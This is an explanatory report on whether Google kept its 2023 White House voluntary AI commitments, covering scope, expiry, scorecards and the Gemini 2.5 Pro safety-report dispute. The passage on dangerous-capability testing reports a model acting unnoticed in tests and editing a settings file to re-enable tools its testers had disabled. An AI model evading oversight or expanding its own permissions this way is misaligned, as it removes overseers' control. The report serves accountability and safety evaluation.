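# How far Google kept its July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

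## What did Google promise in July 2023, and do the promises still apply?

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments cover testing, information sharing, security, the marking of AI-made images and sound, public reporting, and research. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

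The US government had been pressing the companies for some months. According to the White House, the President and Vice President called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 to stress their responsibilities. A second meeting, on cybersecurity threats, followed at the companies' request. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Ee and O'Brien write that security officials worried that summer that attackers would use AI to plan intrusions and that China might steal the leading models. Two senators had also proposed legislation to examine whether AI could help someone build a bioweapon.

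The White House presented the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the document that sets them out. Google still endorsed them in *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, and added its own promise to share "regular progress reports on our work".

### The eight commitments

1. **Red-teaming.** This means deliberate attempts, by staff or outsiders, to make a model behave dangerously, so that the developer finds the flaws before users do. Google promised both internal and external red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The areas for attention include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal harms such as bias.
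2. **Information sharing.** Google promised to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It also promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for common safety standards.
3. **Security of model weights.** The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. For unreleased weights, Google promised to restrict access to staff who need it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a secure environment.
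4. **Outside reports of flaws.** Google promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses in its AI systems, or else to bring those systems into its existing bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.
5. **Watermarks and provenance.** A watermark is a signal hidden in generated content that software can later detect. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it. Google promised "robust" versions of one or both for AI-generated audio and visual content, plus tools with which people can check whether a given item came from its systems. The commitment leaves out text, as Ee and O'Brien noticed at the time.
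6. **Public reporting.** Google promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies usually do this in a model card, a published document that describes a model's abilities, limits, intended uses and safety tests. Longer versions go by the name of technical report or system card.
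7. **Research on societal risks**, including bias, discrimination and privacy, along with support for trust and safety teams and the protection of children.
8. **AI for large public problems**, such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats, together with education and training.

These promises vary widely in how firm they are. It is easy to check whether a company runs a bug bounty that covers its AI systems. A promise to "work toward" something is much looser, and the seventh and eighth commitments are so broad that a company of Google's size would find it hard to break them outright.

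The text sets no deadlines, and no test result, however bad, obliges a company to hold a model back. Ee and O'Brien pointed to the gap between red-teaming and the decision to release, and noted that outside experts might test an earlier version of a model than the one the public gets. The administration appointed no monitor and set no penalties.

The most important gap in the commitments, for anyone judging Google's record, is how little they require companies to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study of all sixteen signatories by Wang, Huang and colleagues, notes that only the sixth commitment obliges companies to make information public. (The first includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures, but through the reports that the sixth requires.) Google could therefore guard its model weights as promised without publishing anything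 about it, so silence on that subject isn't a breach, but it isn't evidence of compliance either.

The commitments are also unclear about when Google must publish its safety reports. The administration's introduction to the pledges described a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", by testing them and publishing the results, but the numbered commitments set no such deadline. Suppose Google releases a model in March and publishes its safety report in April. Google can argue that it met the wording of the sixth commitment, because it did publish a report for that release. But the commitment's stated purpose is that users should understand the limits of the systems they use, and users had no report for the first weeks. The second argument seems stronger, though it relies on the commitment's purpose rather than its wording.

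### Which models the pledges cover

Under a scope clause, any of Google's commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This means models more powerful than any "currently released", including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's own PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The limit applies to five of the eight commitments, those on red-teaming, model weights, outside reports of flaws, watermarks and public reporting.

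The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to 21 July 2023, the threshold stays fixed at the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. If it refers to the day of each new release, the threshold rises whenever any company releases a stronger model.

Under either reading, the pledges cover a new Gemini (the model family that replaced Google's PaLM 2) that beats everything else on the market. If a flagship Gemini is far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023 but slightly weaker than a rival's newest model, the pledges cover it only under the fixed bar. The same is true of a small, cheap model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which outperforms the GPT-4 of 2023 but was weaker than Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rising bar is hard to apply even to a model near the top, because one model may lead in mathematics and another in programming, and the text gives no way to measure "overall".

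The fixed bar still looks like the better reading. The commitments list products that were on sale that month, and under a rising bar a company could escape most of its promises by staying slightly behind the leader. The argument for a rising bar is that the frontier moves, so a bar fixed in 2023 will eventually cover nearly every model a large company makes. But two of the commitments already exclude trivial cases, since the first covers "major" releases and the sixth "significant" ones. The question matters in practice for Google, whose handling of the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew complaints in 2025.

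The White House changed the clause when the second group of companies signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues quote both versions. The later one compares new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company" that makes the commitment. Presumably the drafters changed it because firms such as IBM and Cohere had no model near GPT-4, so the July wording would have committed them to almost nothing. The September wording does not apply to Google, which signed in July. If it did, it would cover each new flagship that improved on Google's previous best, whatever its rivals had done, but not the cheaper models.

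### Whether later events ended the promises

The companies "intend" the pledges to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is the only sentence on how long the pledges last, and it does not give an expiry date or mention a change of president.

The 2023 commitments were separate from Biden's executive order on AI, and revoking the order did not affect them. The White House was still drafting the order when the second group of companies signed the commitments in September 2023. Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that October, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A president can withdraw a predecessor's executive order because it is an instruction to the government. The commitments are the companies' own statements about their own conduct. Wang and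 colleagues also write that the pledges were "not undone".

The Biden administration evidently did not think the order had ended the pledges by requiring developers of the largest models to report safety tests and weight security to the government. In July 2024, nine months after issuing the order, it accepted Apple's signature to the pledges. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

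Two later laws, both of which apply to Google, are more serious candidates. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with heavier duties for the most capable models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to the largest developers and mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cause at least a billion dollars of damage.

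| 2023 commitment | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Requires evaluation and adversarial testing of systemic-risk models | Requires a published framework for assessing catastrophic risk, which the developer must follow |
| Information sharing | Serious incidents go to regulators; no duty to share with rivals | Critical safety incidents go to the state; no duty to share with rivals |
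| Weight security | Requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models | The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights |
| Bounties for outsiders | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Watermarks | Requires machine-readable marking of synthetic content | No equivalent |
| Public reporting | Technical documentation goes mainly to regulators and to firms that build on the model | Requires a public report with each new frontier model, with no duty to cover bias or fairness |
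| Research on societal risks | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| AI for public problems | No equivalent | No equivalent |

One can argue that these laws have met the end condition. The condition refers to "regulations" without specifying whose, and requires them to cover "substantially" the same issues, which is less than all of them. Together, the two laws cover testing, weight security, watermarks and public reporting, which is most of what anyone would want to check. Google also sells much the same models everywhere, so a duty under EU or California law affects what it does elsewhere.

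But Google made the promises to the US federal government, which said in the same document that it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress has passed no such law. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. A national policy framework from the White House (2026) was still a proposal that July. Neither the European nor the Californian law covers all the pledges by itself. The European law leaves most safety documentation out of public view, although the sixth commitment was meant to make such information public. The Californian law doesn't cover watermarks or bias, and neither law requires a bug bounty.

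On balance, the end condition does not seem to have been met. The sentence treats the commitments as a group, though it could also be read to mean that each pledge lapses once some law covers its subject. Under that reading, the weight security pledge would lapse first, but a company that wanted to rely on it ought to say so publicly. Because of the word "intend", even a pledge that still applies is a statement of intent, which no court or agency is responsible for enforcing.

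### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed a second set of voluntary promises at the White House, this time with Trump. The agreement is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" but has become known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the other company signatories were the heads of Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

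The accord, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has four layers of control. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

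The accord's text, as given in these reports, does not mention the 2023 commitments and has no clause replacing earlier promises. The accord also could not meet the 2023 end condition, because it is not a regulation. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which implies that the steps had not yet been codified. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, three of the original seven companies, did not sign it.

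The overlap in substance is also small. A company could comply fully with the accord and still break half of the 2023 commitments. The accord has no promise to publish safety reports, watermark images or pay outsiders for finding flaws. It does go further than the 2023 text on oversight, because it involves an auditor and the board.

The agreement shares the 2023 commitments' main weakness, a lack of enforcement. Trump described it as "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Unlike the 2023 commitments, it now has dates. On 3 December, the White House published a timetable that Google and the other five companies had agreed to after meeting the administration's AI task force. They are to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap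 for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a first review by an independent board committee by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the steps remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A third arrangement, under an executive order of 2 June 2026, is a voluntary government framework for reviewing frontier models, those at or beyond the most capable level of their time. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to release the framework and objected to a confidential process. While it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it repeats, extends or weakens what Google promised in 2023.

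The 2023 commitments still apply by their own terms, but Google's own view of them remains uncertain. Google endorsed them in a July 2023 post without giving an end date, but that post cannot show what the company thinks in 2026. Its signature on the accord doesn't settle the matter either, since a company may sign a new pledge while keeping an old one or quietly dropping it. Whether Google has reaffirmed the 2023 commitments since January 2025 is an open question.

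## How did outside reviewers score Google?

Google published its own account of its progress, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, probably in autumn 2023. The document is undated, but its latest dated link is from 29 August 2023. It goes through the commitments in order and lists what the company had done.

Google was most specific about red-teaming. It took part in a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where more than 2,000 people tested leading language models, and ran a session alongside it in which 30 expert bug hunters tested Google's public AI products. At an internal "Hack-AI-thon", hundreds of specialists held more than 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model. The company also set up a dedicated AI red team. But Google didn't report what any of the testers found, saying only that the internal event had helped it improve the technology's safety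 and security.

The entry on information sharing is weaker. Google had co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices and information, with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Google also counted a safety kiosk for Bard, its chatbot at the time, and a fireside chat at a conference of state legislators. Neither seems likely to pass on information about dangerous capabilities.

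Google gave almost no detail on the security of model weights. It answered the third and fourth commitments with a single list, in which only one item plainly concerns protecting its own models. That item describes tools, internal standards and technical controls that Google was still developing. The list does not mention an insider-threat programme or limits on staff access to weights, though the pledge includes both. Its largest figure, over $12 million in rewards for security researchers, covers flaws in Google's products generally and dates from the year before the pledges. Wang and colleagues later quoted Google's line about "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" as an example of a high-level claim without proof.

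Google also merged its answers on the last three commitments. It wrote that it was publishing regular reports on what its models can and cannot do, but its most recent example was a midyear update on its AI Principles, which concerns company practice and doesn't replace a report on a particular model. Much of the other work it listed, such as AlphaFold (its system for predicting protein structures) and the 2018 AI Principles, was under way well before July 2023, so the document can't show which actions Google took because it had signed the commitments.

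### The one-year reviews

At the first anniversary of the pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment (Heikkila, 2024, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*). All except Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented.

According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found good evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. Merve Hickok, one of the commentators, saw some good practices in how the companies treated their own products, but said they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI* also includes that last comment.

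These verdicts cover the industry as a whole, so they don't show how well Google did. For example, the verdict on outside reports is the same for a company with a generous bug bounty and a company with none. The verdicts also rest largely on what companies chose to tell a journalist in brief replies. The same caution applies to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a newsletter article from the same summer that called adherence "patchy". Its author disclosed having a partner who works at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

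### A scorecard of thirty indicators

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored Google separately, and their study is by far the most detailed of these reviews. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test taken from the wording of a commitment. One indicator is whether the company runs an insider-threat programme, and another is whether it reports its models' limitations. They applied all 30 to each of the 16 signatories, making 480 decisions.

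Two of the researchers made every decision independently, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team then settled any disagreements. The researchers counted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, so leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count for or against a company.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 initial decisions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. Companies passed slightly more than half of the tests, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. They are probably right, but this means another careful team could have reached somewhat different scores.

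Google met 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7%. That put it third, behind OpenAI with 25 (83.3%) and Anthropic with 24 (80%), and just ahead of Microsoft with 22. The average score across companies was 53%.

The study's earlier preprint instead gives Google 80% and places it fourth, behind a three-way tie at 83.3%. But the preprint's own table of Google's results adds up to 23, so the published figure is the one to use. The averages in the table below come from the preprint, and the published text implies slightly different averages for a couple of commitments.

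| Commitment | Indicators Google met | Google's score | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% |
| Weight security | 1 of 3 | 33% | 17% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 | 100% | 55% |
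| AI for public problems | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |

Google scored above average on every commitment. It was the only company with full marks for research on societal risks, mainly because only it and Inflection could show that they empower their trust and safety teams. Google's team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a launch. Google's full marks for watermarking mean less because 14 companies got them, many by default because their main models don't generate images or sound.

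### The seven indicators Google missed

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find adequate public evidence, which is different from finding a broken promise. Some of the seven zeros count against Google considerably more than others.

The most damaging score is the one for **results of adversarial testing**. Google described three types of external testing in its technical report on Gemini but did not publish the results. The sixth commitment is a promise to publish reports, which it says should include "the results of adversarial testing", so the lack of public evidence is itself a shortfall. The text allows for the danger that some results would help attackers when it discusses evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but it does not excuse leaving out the results altogether. One could still argue that "should" is softer than "will".

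The zero for **new bounties** hardly counts against Google, because the pledge let companies either create a new bounty for AI flaws or extend an existing one. Google extended its bug bounty to cover attacks on generative AI, which earned it one of the two points available under the fourth commitment. It appears to have done what it promised, despite receiving only half the points.

Google missed two indicators on weight security, one for security practices and one for an insider-threat programme. The researchers found no information about how Google protected the weights of Gemini models, and they did not accept general good practice in cloud security as a substitute. Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic got the point for insider threats. It would be surprising if Google had no such programme, since it is a very large company with decades of experience in guarding trade secrets, but the evidence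 does not show whether it has one.

To earn the point for **sharing with government**, a company needed a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information. This test is stricter than the pledge, which only asks companies to "work toward" sharing, but OpenAI and Anthropic passed it through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), access to their models. Google mentioned conferences and other meetings but didn't make clear whether it had shared anything confidential there.

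To get the point for the **range of risks red-teamed**, a company had to cover every risk listed in the first commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got it. Google's Gemini report discusses weapons and societal risks, among others, but not what happens when a model uses tools or interacts with other systems. Wang and colleagues' reason for giving Anthropic the point mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but it doesn't mention tool use either. They may have had further evidence, but it is hard to see from their stated reasons why Anthropic got the point and Google didn't.

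None of the 16 companies got the point for **helping citizens understand AI**, which required a sustained programme covering AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Reviewers would be unlikely to miss a public education programme, so a zero here probably does mean that Google had none that fitted the description. The description may have been too demanding, since no company met it.

### How firm is third place?

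Each of the top four companies scored one indicator above the next, so Google's rank could have been different if the researchers had made other reasonable choices.

The reviewers counted every indicator equally, so commitments with more indicators count more. Public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as outside reports of flaws, with two. This helps Google, which did well on public reporting and badly on weight security, which has only three indicators. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Google scores 72%, the average of the percentages in the table, and drops to fourth behind OpenAI (85%), Anthropic (77%) and Microsoft (74%).

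Treating the two bounty options as a single indicator also helps Google. The pledge joins them with "or", so a company would pass by doing either. Google keeps its 23 points, now out of 29. Anthropic, which had earned both bounty points, loses one and also finishes with 23 of 29. With both changes, Google moves up to second with 78%, a point ahead of Anthropic.

Anthropic's score also includes four watermarking points it received by default because it made no image or audio models. Excluding those points, it would have 20 of 26, or 76.9%, against Google's 76.7%. OpenAI stays first in all of these versions. Google belongs in the leading group, but it matters little whether it came second, third or fourth.

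### Jones's trial reports

All of this scoring relies on documents, but Adam Jones (2024), in *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?*, also tested what companies did in practice. In February 2024 Jones read the companies' procedures for reporting flaws, then sent in test reports to see whether the procedures worked. The review covered both security holes and flaws in the models' behaviour.

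Google scored 20 out of 20. Google DeepMind, which Jones listed separately under similar commitments to the British government, got 18. Anthropic got 13, Amazon and Adobe got 6 each, and IBM got 5. Companies generally handled security holes much better than flaws in model behaviour, and those that used one procedure for both did better.

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite ranking from Jones on the fourth commitment, giving Anthropic full marks and Google half. They scored companies on which kinds of bounty they had announced, while Jones mostly gave points for a reporting channel that someone answers. Jones notes that a company could have earned 17 of the 20 points by listing a contact email and replying to messages. That left at most three points for rewards, which are the main subject of the American pledge.

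Even so, the evidence that Google kept this commitment is good. It had a bug bounty that covered AI, and its reporting channel worked when an outsider tried it. That trial took place in a single month, so it doesn't prove that the channel always works. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites a case study in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report of a flaw in language software.

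### Weak points in the evidence

Some of Google's 23 points rest on documents that do not quite support them. Google got its only point on weight security for limiting access to staff who need it, apparently based on a general page about how it protects its production services. The study's criteria require controls specific to model weights. Cohere, a smaller AI company, had published a similar statement about limiting access to its cloud infrastructure and sensitive tools, but Wang and colleagues denied it the point because protecting infrastructure is not the same as protecting weights. By that standard, Google should probably have scored zero on weight security.

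The study also credits Google with listing intended uses in its model card for Gemini, but the card it cites appears to be for Gemma, a separate family of models whose weights anyone can download. The point for listing inappropriate uses seems to be based on Gemma's policy as well. Google may have published equivalents for Gemini, in which case the scores are right and only the citations are wrong. If Google lost these two points and the one for weight access, it would score 20 of 30, the same as Amazon and Meta.

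Other points were correctly awarded under the study's rules but show less than one might think. Google earned two information-sharing points for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, though the researchers could not see what, if anything, it had shared there. It earned the watermarking points largely through SynthID, Google DeepMind's system for marking AI-generated content. The criteria require a mark on the output of "any" of a company's public models, so a company could earn these points with a mark that covers few of its products or disappears when someone edits the file.

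The scores are also older than the study's publication date suggests. They don't cover anything Google did after December 2024, including its handling of the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers meant to judge each company's flagship model as of the end of that year, but for Google they list Gemini 1.0, which came out in December 2023. Google had since released Gemini 1.5 and begun releasing Gemini 2.0. This matters most for public reporting, which Google promised for every significant new release. Google's 86% on that commitment is based mainly on the technical report for one model, with the Gemma documents filling two of the gaps, so it doesn't show whether Google published as much about later models.

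## Did Google test its models before release and publish the results?

Google promised to red-team its major new models and to publish safety reports on its significant ones. The two promises are best judged together, because outsiders learn about the testing mostly from the reports.

The red-teaming pledge covers weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. According to the wording quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), each report should include the safety evaluations, limitations that affect what the model is suited for, a discussion of societal risks, and the results of the adversarial tests used to judge whether the model was fit for release.

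### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. The company advertised it as beating rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and within days opened it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming", and that Google had run its internal evaluations before the release. The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google releases such versions in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes a card when the model goes into full production.

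Google had still not published a card when Fortune ran Nolan and Kahn's article on 9 April. They wrote that Google had apparently broken the 2023 commitments. They also cited two later sets of promises: a G7 code of conduct from October 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long, according to Fortune. Google said it had done red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests "prior to release", but gave no results for either. The safety figures came from automated checks of how often the model broke Google's content rules, compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The card described some general limitations, such as hallucination, but did not discuss bias. It supplied two of the four things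 a report should contain, the limitations and part of the safety evaluations.

Google added the dangerous-capability results in a 17-page update on 28 April, after users had waited 34 days for them. The update mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them. A longer technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June.

In *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), from the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of breaking its promises. Hassabis is the company's chief executive. The letter bases this only on Google's Seoul pledges and does not mention the White House. At Seoul, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part. The signatories wanted Google to treat any publicly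 accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside testers for each release.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that these groups included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said the UK institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

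The case against Google is strongest on the Seoul pledge to explain who takes part in testing. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls this an explicit violation, which seems fair, since Google gave the information only in August. But the 2023 commitments do not require Google to name outside testers, so this failure does not break them.

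### Does an experimental release need a report?

The reporting pledge covers "all new significant model public releases within scope", and makes no exception for previews or experiments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was new, and its release is hard to call insignificant because Google described the model as its most advanced for complex tasks. Google had also offered it to everyone who used its free service, which weakens the argument, implied by Doshi's explanation, that only the production launch counted as a release. That argument would hold for a trial with a few hundred selected users.

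The label also marked no difference in the model itself. Google's first card, published in April, covered the same model that supposedly did not need one. Google ran the card's benchmarks on the experimental version of 25 March. When it revised the card on 9 May, it added a footnote saying that the model it had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now be called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

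Nolan and Kahn thought the model was "almost certainly" within the scope of the 2023 commitments. It was far stronger than GPT-4, so it was covered if the threshold is fixed at its July 2023 level. If the threshold rises with each rival's release, whether the model was covered is slightly more debatable. In Google's own comparison, the model led on tests of scientific and general knowledge but scored 63.8% on a programming test, behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70.3%. It would be odd for Google to use that result to argue that the model wasn't covered after advertising it as the leader.

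Google's better defence is that the pledge set no deadline, and it published a model card and then the dangerous-capability results within five weeks. A short delay may also be reasonable, since requiring every report on release day might make safety staff rush the tests. But Google never announced a grace period, and it said it had finished its testing before the release. If so, it could have published at least a summary that day.

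The delay therefore defeated the purpose of the pledge without clearly breaching its wording. The content of the cards fell short more clearly. Neither the April nor the May version gives red-teaming results, and Google said in both that its safety figures came from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming". Neither discusses fairness or bias, apart from a rule against hate speech in the May version.

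### What had Google tested by the release date?

Google said it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. That is probably true of its routine safety checks, but it is less clear whether Google had finished testing the model for dangerous capabilities by then.

Google runs those tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for handling severe risks. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Each level has an alert threshold set below it. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that any model it builds before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. In 2025, this assumption let Google release a new model based on tests of an older one.

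Google wrote in the 9 May revision of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made the company confident that the new model would probably stay below the critical levels. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, the model stayed below those levels but crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on protections.

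The card does not give dates for these tests. The April version lists the framework's evaluations among those run before release, while the May version describes them separately and drops the words "prior to release". This may just be an editing change. But if Google ran the tests after 25 March, it learned that the model had crossed a warning line only after the public had started using it.

The results are fairly detailed. In one set of hacking exercises, the model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. It passed 2 of 5 tests of whether it could act without being noticed, and 2 of 11 tests of whether it could understand and change its own circumstances.

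Google's testing covered the five areas in the red-teaming pledge unevenly. It tested hacking most thoroughly. On weapons, Google's experts examined the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They left chemistry to the outside testers, whose findings Google did not report, though Google's own multiple-choice tests did include chemistry. Some exercises involved tools. In one, the model had to change a settings file to give itself tools that the testers had disabled, and it succeeded in 46% of 50 attempts. None of the exercises involved physical systems, and Google reported no test of self-replication or bias.

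The red-teaming pledge also required outside testers. Google evidently used some, but it has not said when any of them had the model, except for the UK institute. It is unknown whether any outsider red-teamed Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release.

### Did the practice change after 2025?

Google's reporting has improved since then, most clearly in its timing.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
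|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 25 March 2025 | November 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| First card or safety report | 16 April 2025 | With the release | October 2026 |
| Dangerous-capability results | Added 28 April 2025 | Yes, in a separate report | Yes |
| Tool use | Partly | Not established | Partly, under loss of control |
| Self-replication | No | Not established | Not established |
| Results of adversarial testing | Not in the cards | Not established | Sections on jailbreaks |
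| Outside testers named | Only to TIME, five months later | No | Not established |

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promised more information than in earlier cards on training data, distribution and intended uses. The separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers the tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework and explains how Google chose which weapons scenarios to worry about. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, gave Google credit for publishing the card and safety results along with the model this time, but was disappointed that it still did not name its outside testers.

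It is clearly possible to name outside testers. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, names nine for another developer, including the British and American government institutes, and describes what each examined. Google gave TIME three testers' names in August but then named none in the Gemini 3 Pro documents. Some testers may ask for anonymity, but that would hardly explain the omission.

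Google was more cautious with Gemini 4, first giving Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). This was not a public release in the ordinary sense, so the reporting pledge did not yet apply. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access on 13 October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety the same day.

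Google's full account, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to more than 90 pages. It has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk or trick a model out of its restrictions. Jailbreak tests are adversarial tests, so these sections address the item missing from the Gemini 2.5 Pro cards. The report also assesses whether people could lose control of the model, and whether it cheats or exceeds its instructions. Self-replication does not appear in any of the headings on dangerous capabilities, though Google may cover it under loss of control.

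Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates from February 2026, when the company considered that model its most advanced. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model on 28 October, and Google released that model to the public on 10 November. The pledge requires a report on Carbon because it is new and Google calls it its strongest model, even though the report on Argon was only weeks old. It is not established whether Google had published a report on Carbon by 10 November.

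### How Google decides what to test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. The current one, version 3.1 (2026), dates from 17 April 2026 and covers four risk areas: weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for models that speed up AI research or act against their makers' intentions. It also adds a set of lower thresholds, "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but less than severe.

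Google now promises to assess a new frontier model against these levels before its "first external deployment". The only stated exception, which an internal governance body must approve, is for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. An experimental model open to everyone does not seem to qualify for this exception.

The rule is looser for later versions of a model. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if it also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide, Google looks at things like the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may run a lighter set of safety tests.

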